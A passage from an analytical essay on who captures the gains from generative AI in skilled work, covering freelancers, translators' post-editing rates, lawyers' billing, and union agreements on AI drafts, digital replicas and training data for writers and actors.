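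Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their own work, and 13 of those also said it was replacing freelancers. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind" because each person adopts AI to stay competitive, while other people's use of the same tools pushes down the price of the work. One man said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge between $1 and $3. He blamed this first on inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and only then on AI and template websites such as Canva.

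Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most were students, and selling low-priced logos is very different from selling legal advice. The interviews show that clients use this argument but not how often it works.

A web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing it takes a fairly senior developer, who may be able to charge well for the remaining work.

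### Translators: who runs the machine?

Translators have faced this problem longer than most professionals. Google introduced translation based on neural networks in the 2010s, and *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found that the number of translation jobs on a major freelance platform then dropped considerably for the languages it covered. The drop was larger for standardised work than for creative work. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that greater use of Google Translate was associated with lower employment of translators.

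The 2026 Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that US translators' pay relative to the national average peaked around 2010 and has now fallen below that average for the first time. These figures cover only employees. Freelancers may have done worse, since the number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

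The work has also changed to include post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's first draft. Many freelancers get their work from agencies, which can run the machine themselves and pay only for the correction. Researchers can therefore compare translators who control the tool with those whose agencies control it.

Suppose an agency pays €0.10 a word for a 2,000-word text that takes five hours to translate. The translator earns €200, or €40 an hour. If she uses her own tool and finishes in three hours at the same rate per word, she earns €67 an hour. If the agency runs the tool and pays €0.06 a word, she earns €120 for the three hours. Her hourly pay is still €40, and she needs 67% more text to fill the same hours. If careful checking brings the job to four hours, she earns only €30 an hour.

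The speeds are invented, but the rates are the averages for agency work in Belgium reported in *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of 176 freelancers there and 194 in Switzerland conducted between June 2024 and January 2025. Some agencies have cut rates further. A translator of television subtitles told the Financial Times that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation but paid $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour.

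Swiss translators often have more control over how they charge for post-editing:

| | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editors who work for agencies | 80% | 34% |
| Post-editors who work for direct clients | 16% | 60% |
| Most common way of charging for post-editing | by the word | by the hour |
| Freelancers satisfied with their income | 38% | 60% |

Swiss freelancers charged direct clients about 90 francs an hour for post-editing (correcting machine translations), about what they charged for revising a human translation. With an hourly rate, the client pays for the extra time it takes to fix a poor machine translation, whereas translators who charge by the word are not paid for that time.

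Direct clients also paid more than agencies for ordinary translation in both countries. The comparison suggests that a translator's relationship with the client matters more to her pay than having her own software. It doesn't prove that dropping an agency would raise her income, because the Swiss respondents had more experience, the survey didn't adjust for Switzerland's higher prices, and finding direct clients takes unpaid time.

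Survey results differ on how far translators' rates have fallen. The European Language Industry Survey found an overall decline in freelancers' prices and workloads in 2024, for the first time in its history. Girletti and Lefer contrast this with another European survey from the same year, in which about 70% of respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger views than other translators, and neither could count people who had already left the profession.

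Post-editing is still a minority of many translators' work. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a British survey in which it made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. In the paper's own survey of Quebec translators in late 2025, 29% said AI had made them think of leaving the profession.

Refusing post-editing work may not help translators if others accept it. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they turn it down and that less experienced people take their place. The expertise model predicts this outcome when a tool does the hardest part of a job.

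AI can also reduce the income of translators who don't use it. In a January 2024 Society of Authors survey, 37% of translators had used generative AI in their work, and more than 40% said it had reduced their income, according to Book Business' *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators*. Some of the translators who reported lost income must therefore not have used it.

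Lower prices also bring in new work. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reports that combined machine and human translation tends to cost about 40% less than conventional translation, and that customers responded by having more documents translated. Whether translators gain depends on how much demand grows as prices fall and how long clients keep paying for a human check. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to use machine translation without a human check.

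### Lawyers and the billable hour

Lawyers' fees show more clearly how the method of charging divides the gain. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour for a job that takes 10 hours, so the client pays $4,000. A tool then cuts the job to six hours:

- With hourly billing, the client pays $2,400 and the lawyer still earns $400 an hour.
- With a fixed fee of $4,000, the lawyer earns $667 an hour.
- If the client negotiates the fixed fee down to $3,000, the lawyer earns $500 an hour and the client saves $1,000.

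An AI tool might cut a lawyer's ten-hour job to six hours. If she bills by the hour, she gains nothing from the tool, and her income for the day falls by 40% unless she fills the other four hours with paid work. A fixed fee lets her keep some or all of the gain for as long as the client agrees to the fee.

In a large firm, the partners own the business and bill clients for the hours of salaried junior lawyers, called associates. Suppose an associate costs the firm $150 an hour, or $1,500 for ten hours, whether or not it can bill for all of them. On the original ten-hour job, the partners keep $2,500. If the job takes six hours and they bill by the hour, they keep $900 unless they find her other work to bill for. They therefore have good reason to raise hourly rates, switch to fixed fees or hire fewer associates.

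Some of the largest clients are now demanding a share of the savings. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026), a trade-press article that draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes what three American banks are doing:

- Citigroup asks law firms to compete for work and to explain how much AI is saving them. Its global head of legal expects costs per transaction to "come down significantly".
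- Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its external legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees.
- Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves and expects a share of the benefit.

So far, hourly rates have kept rising. According to figures the article cites from Persuit, a legal technology company, associates at the largest US firms charge an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33% since 2023, while partners' rates rose by 29%. If the lawyer in the example raised her rate by 33%, to $532 an hour, the six-hour job would cost $3,192 and the client would save about $800 instead of $1,600.

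Higher rates could therefore be one way firms keep part of the gain from AI. But rates can rise for many other reasons, and the figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the legal market. They also don't show how many hours firms billed or what they paid associates.

The banks' plans are better evidence of what clients want than of what clients will get. Banks are among the most powerful buyers of legal services, whereas a family that needs a lawyer for a house purchase can't ask several large firms to bid. An adviser at Citi's law firms group said there was not yet a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing, even for banks. She expected fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for more complex work.

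If she is right, the gains on routine work will depend on how hard firms compete for it. On complex work, hourly billing would mean that any time saved lowers the client's bill, unless the firm raised its rates. None of this yet shows whether AI has raised or lowered lawyers' own pay.

### What controlling the tool can secure

A self-employed lawyer has good reason to buy the tool even if its spread makes her worse off. The table shows what she would earn per hour on the same job at different fixed fees, before paying for the tool:

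| Fee for the job | With the tool (6 hours) | Without the tool (10 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $667 | $400 |
| $3,000 | $500 | $300 |
| $2,400 | $400 | $240 |
| $2,000 | $333 | $200 |

If a lawyer is the first to have the AI tool, her fee stays near $4,000 and she keeps the whole gain. Once her rivals have it too, they can undercut her. As long as lawyers can earn $400 an hour on other work, competition would push the fee no lower than $2,400, at which point clients get the whole benefit. The fee could fall further if there isn't enough other work to fill the time saved, or if clients start doing part of the job themselves.

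At $2,000, every lawyer with the tool earns less than before it existed, but one who gave it up would earn even less, only $200 an hour. This is an example of Hasan's adoption bind. If surveyed, these lawyers would say the tool was worth paying for, although they would all be better off if nobody had it.

When a professional pays for her own AI tool, an employer or agency can't take the gain before it reaches her. She can also choose which jobs to use it on and how to charge for them. These choices help her most when the client doesn't know how long the work takes, which is why Goldman Sachs's request for information matters. A lawyer who has to disclose that a job took six hours will find it harder to defend a fee based on ten.

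Hasan notes that freelancers also have to learn new tools in their own time and at their own expense. *From Producing to Validating* argues that pressure to deliver quickly can also discourage them from developing deeper skills, which would make them easier to replace. This risk is plausible, but the paper's argument doesn't measure how many freelancers face it.

To keep her fees up for longer, a professional needs something her rivals and clients can't get by subscribing to the same tool. A good public profile now helps less on Upwork. Direct relationships with clients seem to help translators, and the ability to finish what a chatbot can't may help senior developers. A lawyer may know a client's affairs well enough that a cheaper rival would need many hours to catch up. That advantage may also shrink if the client can give its files to another firm's AI tool.

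## Negotiated agreements on AI in skilled work

When an experienced translator turns down post-editing, a less experienced one takes the job, so one person's refusal changes little. A union can set terms for everyone at once, and several have done so for AI. Their agreements may cover how people use a tool, payment for the data that trains it, job security or a share of the gains.

The best-known agreement covers American film and television writers. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reached it with the major studios in September 2023, after a 148-day strike (Los Angeles Times, *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?*, 2023).

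### What the writers won in 2023

In the contract text, published by WGA (2023), the studios accept that AI is not a writer and that text it generates is not "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. Several rules build on this:

- If a studio asks a writer to work from an unpublished AI-generated script, it has to pay her as if she had started from nothing.
- The AI text can't reduce her credit, or cost her the rights that the first writer of original material keeps.
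- The studio has to tell her that AI produced the text.
- It can't make her use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can make her use one that checks for plagiarism.

The first rule governs who gets the gain from an AI draft. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, and an AI draft cuts the writer's work from ten weeks to six. These figures are invented:

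| | Fee | Weeks of work | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes from scratch | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| She reworks an AI draft for a rewrite fee | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 |
| She reworks an AI draft under the 2023 agreement | $100,000 | 6 | $16,667 |

Without the rule, the studio saves $60,000 and her weekly pay falls by a third. With it, the studio saves nothing on her fee and her weekly pay rises by two-thirds. The studio can't avoid this by hiring a cheaper writer to polish the draft, because it would owe that writer the same minimum.

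Credit matters because studios pay residuals, the fees for reusing a film or programme, to the credited writers. Until 2026, a television writer with credit for the script alone received only the script's part of some residuals, even if nobody had credit for the story. She now gets the full amount, which is 44 to 54% more, according to the WGA summary of the 2026 agreement.

The protection only sets a floor, so a writer who is usually paid $300,000 could still be offered less for a job that starts from an AI draft. Studios pay many television writers by the week, so those writers lose pay if AI shortens the job, as a lawyer who bills by the hour would. The AI article also doesn't require a studio to hire a writer, although the 2023 agreement separately set minimum staffing for writers' rooms.

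A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent, which the studio can refuse if AI might weaken its copyright. If she gets consent, the script still counts as her own work, and she is owed at least the usual minimum however quickly she finishes. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argued that the agreement's AI article protects studios as much as writers. That seems right for this clause, because the studio can refuse a writer's use of AI but she has no right to turn down an AI draft that it tells her to work from.

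### Training data and the 2026 round

The Guild and the studios did not settle in 2023 whether studios could use scripts to train AI. Both sides reserved their legal rights, so writers who had kept certain rights in their scripts could still argue that training infringed those rights. The studios also agreed to meet the Guild twice a year, if asked, to discuss how they were using AI.

The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms and adds one on AI training. A studio that licenses scripts to an AI developer must notify the Guild in writing, and meet to discuss the licence if the Guild asks (WGA, 2026). This applies only if the developer is unaffiliated with the studio, pays for the licence and is training a system that it sells to the public. A studio that trained a private tool on its own archive wouldn't have to notify the Guild, though the Guild could raise the subject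 at a twice-yearly meeting.

The new clause doesn't guarantee writers any money or let them block a licence. According to the Guild's summary, the discussion can include pay for writers, but the contract mentions only "remuneration, if any", without specifying who would receive it. The clause is probably useful mainly for the information it gives the Guild, which can't ask for a share of a deal it doesn't know about.

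Writers may have had other priorities. The Guild describes its health fund as a key focus of the 2026 talks, and it won a projected $280 million in new contributions from the studios. It has also pursued the dispute over training in court, joining other entertainment unions in an October 2026 brief supporting the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Guild also tries to keep writers' ideas out of the studios' records. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, advises them to refuse AI transcription when they pitch a project, because a transcript gives the studio free written material.

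### Actors and their digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a performer's face or voice. *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a bulletin from the American screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, explains that the employer legally owns a replica made from an actor's work on a film, but needs her consent to use it and in most cases has to pay her again. Hart and Moore define ownership as the power to stop others from using an asset, so in their sense the actor owns part of the replica.

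Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement, a producer that uses an actor's digital replica estimates how many days she would have worked in person and pays her for them at her usual daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. She also earns residuals, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If her rate is $2,000 and the scenes would have taken three days, she gets $6,000 without going to the set. The producer can still save on crew and locations. It could also reduce her fee by estimating two days instead of three, but it has to make the estimate in good faith.

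The 2026 agreement closed several gaps, as the Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes:

- The same protections now clearly apply to replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan.
- A producer that uses a replica the actor already had made has to pay at least the minimum daily rate, where previously the fee was open to negotiation.
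- For productions that start filming from July 2027, dubbing an actor into another language with a replica requires her consent.
- Producers can't use replicas during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The strike rule may matter most for bargaining. A union's threat to strike is weak if the studio can keep filming with replicas of the union's members. In the bargaining formula, the rule prevents replicas from improving the studio's fallback.

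Actors also worry about synthetics, AI-generated performers that don't copy any identifiable person. The union was expected to ask producers who used one to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider this. They agreed instead to use a synthetic in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value" over both a live actor and a replica. The studios must first notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can seek damages through arbitration. These terms protect actors' jobs more than they give actors a share of the gains.

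The actors accepted nearly the same notice clause on training data as the writers, so in film they can discuss AI training but not refuse it. SAG-AFTRA says that the actors' 2025 agreement on advertisements, by contrast, prohibits training AI on performers' data without consent, and that using a replica to generate a performance costs 1.5 times the usual session fee.

### Journalists and software testers

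Journalists' agreements have concentrated on how AI is used and on job security. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that contracts negotiated by the NewsGuild, an American union, have dealt with protecting members' work and with human oversight of AI-assisted journalism.

A union contract at the political news company Politico requires 60 days' notice of AI tools that would significantly affect journalists' jobs. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by introducing AI products without proper notice or human oversight. The case shows that a union can enforce a rule on AI when the employer publishes the output. The dispute concerned procedure and editorial standards, not how to share the money that AI saved.

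Software testers at Microsoft's game company ZeniMax negotiated a similar term in December 2023. Microsoft agreed to tell their union when AI might affect members' work and to bargain over the effects if asked. The term governs the use of AI and lets the testers negotiate over jobs or pay, but it does not guarantee either.

### Consultation and sectoral bargaining in Europe

Many European employees have a say over new technology without having to strike for it. In Germany, staff can elect a works council, which represents them within the company and is separate from a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the council has also been able to call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

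An AI assistant that logs each accountant's corrections would probably count as such technology. The council could then insist, before any training starts, on limits to what the firm records or how it uses the records. This helps workers who mainly worry that the tool will learn to replace them. But works councils generally can't negotiate pay that a union agreement already covers, so they have more influence over how a tool is used than over how the money it makes is shared.

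Other European rules give workers information rather than a veto. Spanish employers must tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions, as Marciniak explains. An EU directive requires digital labour platforms to inform and consult workers and to have humans review automated decisions. A professional who knows how an algorithm rates her can challenge the rating, but her employer can still keep all the savings from AI.

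Sectoral agreements can deal with pay directly. Marciniak cites a 2025 review by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found agreements and talks on AI in several sectors but uneven coverage. The Danish study of chatbot users suggests that coverage could vary widely among professionals. Among those under collective agreements, 96% of teachers had their pay set centrally, compared with 4% of legal professionals. A national agreement could therefore give nearly all of these teachers a share of the gains from AI, while most of these legal professionals would still have to negotiate locally.

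### Bargaining jointly over information

Professionals without a common employer could still bargain collectively with companies that want their work as training data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information pool their rights and have an organisation they trust bargain for them over payment, permitted uses and reporting.

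Vincent and colleagues argue that competition pushes the price of information down towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which is almost nothing. If 1,000 translators each offer an AI company similar archives, each has a reason to undercut the others rather than sell nothing. But if they refuse together, as in the model of collective data ownership, the company has to pay or do without. This works only if the company can't get the same material elsewhere, so Vincent and colleagues also want producers to block unauthorised access to it.

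Competition law is the main legal obstacle. American employees can bargain over wages through a union, but when self-employed people agree on their fees, the law generally treats them as competing businesses fixing prices. The distinction is awkward for a freelance translator who faces the same pressure on pay as an employee but has fewer protections. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to issue guidance or a "safe harbor", a rule that such ventures are lawful if they meet certain conditions.

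The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow some self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively, including those who earn at least half their income from one client. A translator who depends on a single agency could qualify, but a lawyer with 30 clients probably couldn't.

### Objections and replies

The first objection to these terms is that they can discourage the adoption of AI. In the screenplay example, an AI draft saves the studio $60,000 without the rule and nothing with it, so the studio has little reason to commission one unless it makes the film better. If AI drafts would have made films cheaper, audiences lose too. Defenders can reply that the rule gives the incentive to the writer instead, because she keeps the time she saves by using AI herself. That is a good answer if the studio consents to her using it, but otherwise the agreement could hold back a useful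 tool.

Minimum fees can also protect established writers at the expense of newcomers. A beginner might gladly accept $40,000 to turn an AI draft into a usable script, but if the studio must pay anyone $100,000 for the job, it will probably choose someone with more experience. Beginners also have little say in the rules. Members of the actors' union approved their 2026 agreement with 91% of the vote, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts turnout at 19%, and people trying to enter the profession had no vote.

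Newcomers who are hired receive the same minimum and the same right to credit as anyone else. The 2026 writers' agreement also extends a requirement to employ writers during production to more programmes, which should help some newcomers gain experience. These terms help people who have already been hired, so they only partly answer the objection. Even Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, in a footnote, that collective action could produce an unhealthy "labor cartel", though they consider the concentration of power in AI companies the greater danger.

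Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Writers can't easily tell whether AI wrote a script they receive, and studios have the same difficulty detecting AI use in writers' own drafts. The actors' agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty will deter studios.

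Whether he is right depends on the size of the damages. Suppose a studio saves $50,000 in pay by using a synthetic, and there is a 25% chance that the union finds out, goes to arbitration and wins. If damages equalled the lost pay, the studio would expect to pay $12,500 and would still gain from the breach. Damages would have to exceed $200,000 for the studio to expect a loss. Under the agreement, damages need not be limited to what a human would have earned, so they could be high enough to deter a breach, but this isn't guaranteed.

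Records would raise the chance of detection. The actors' video game agreement requires employers to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how they calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. A union can check such a report against its members' contracts, but it is harder to check what an AI company used for training.

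### Measuring the effect on pay

None of these agreements shows how much its AI terms added to anyone's income. Marciniak treats the Hollywood terms as examples of enforceable rules but doesn't estimate their effect on pay. Vincent and colleagues make a proposal but don't test it.

The general pay rises in the contracts can't fill this gap. Most of the writers' minimum fees rose by about 13% in stages under the 2023 agreement and will rise by about 11% under the 2026 one. These increases apply whether or not a job involves AI, and they reflect inflation and what the union gave up elsewhere. A writer's annual income also depends on how often she works, and the Guild says the industry has been contracting.

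A better test would compare the fees and working time of writers on similar projects inside and outside the agreement, before and after studios began using AI drafts. It would also have to count writers who found no work, because if studios responded to the rule by commissioning fewer scripts, the writers they still hired could earn more per week while writers as a group earned less.
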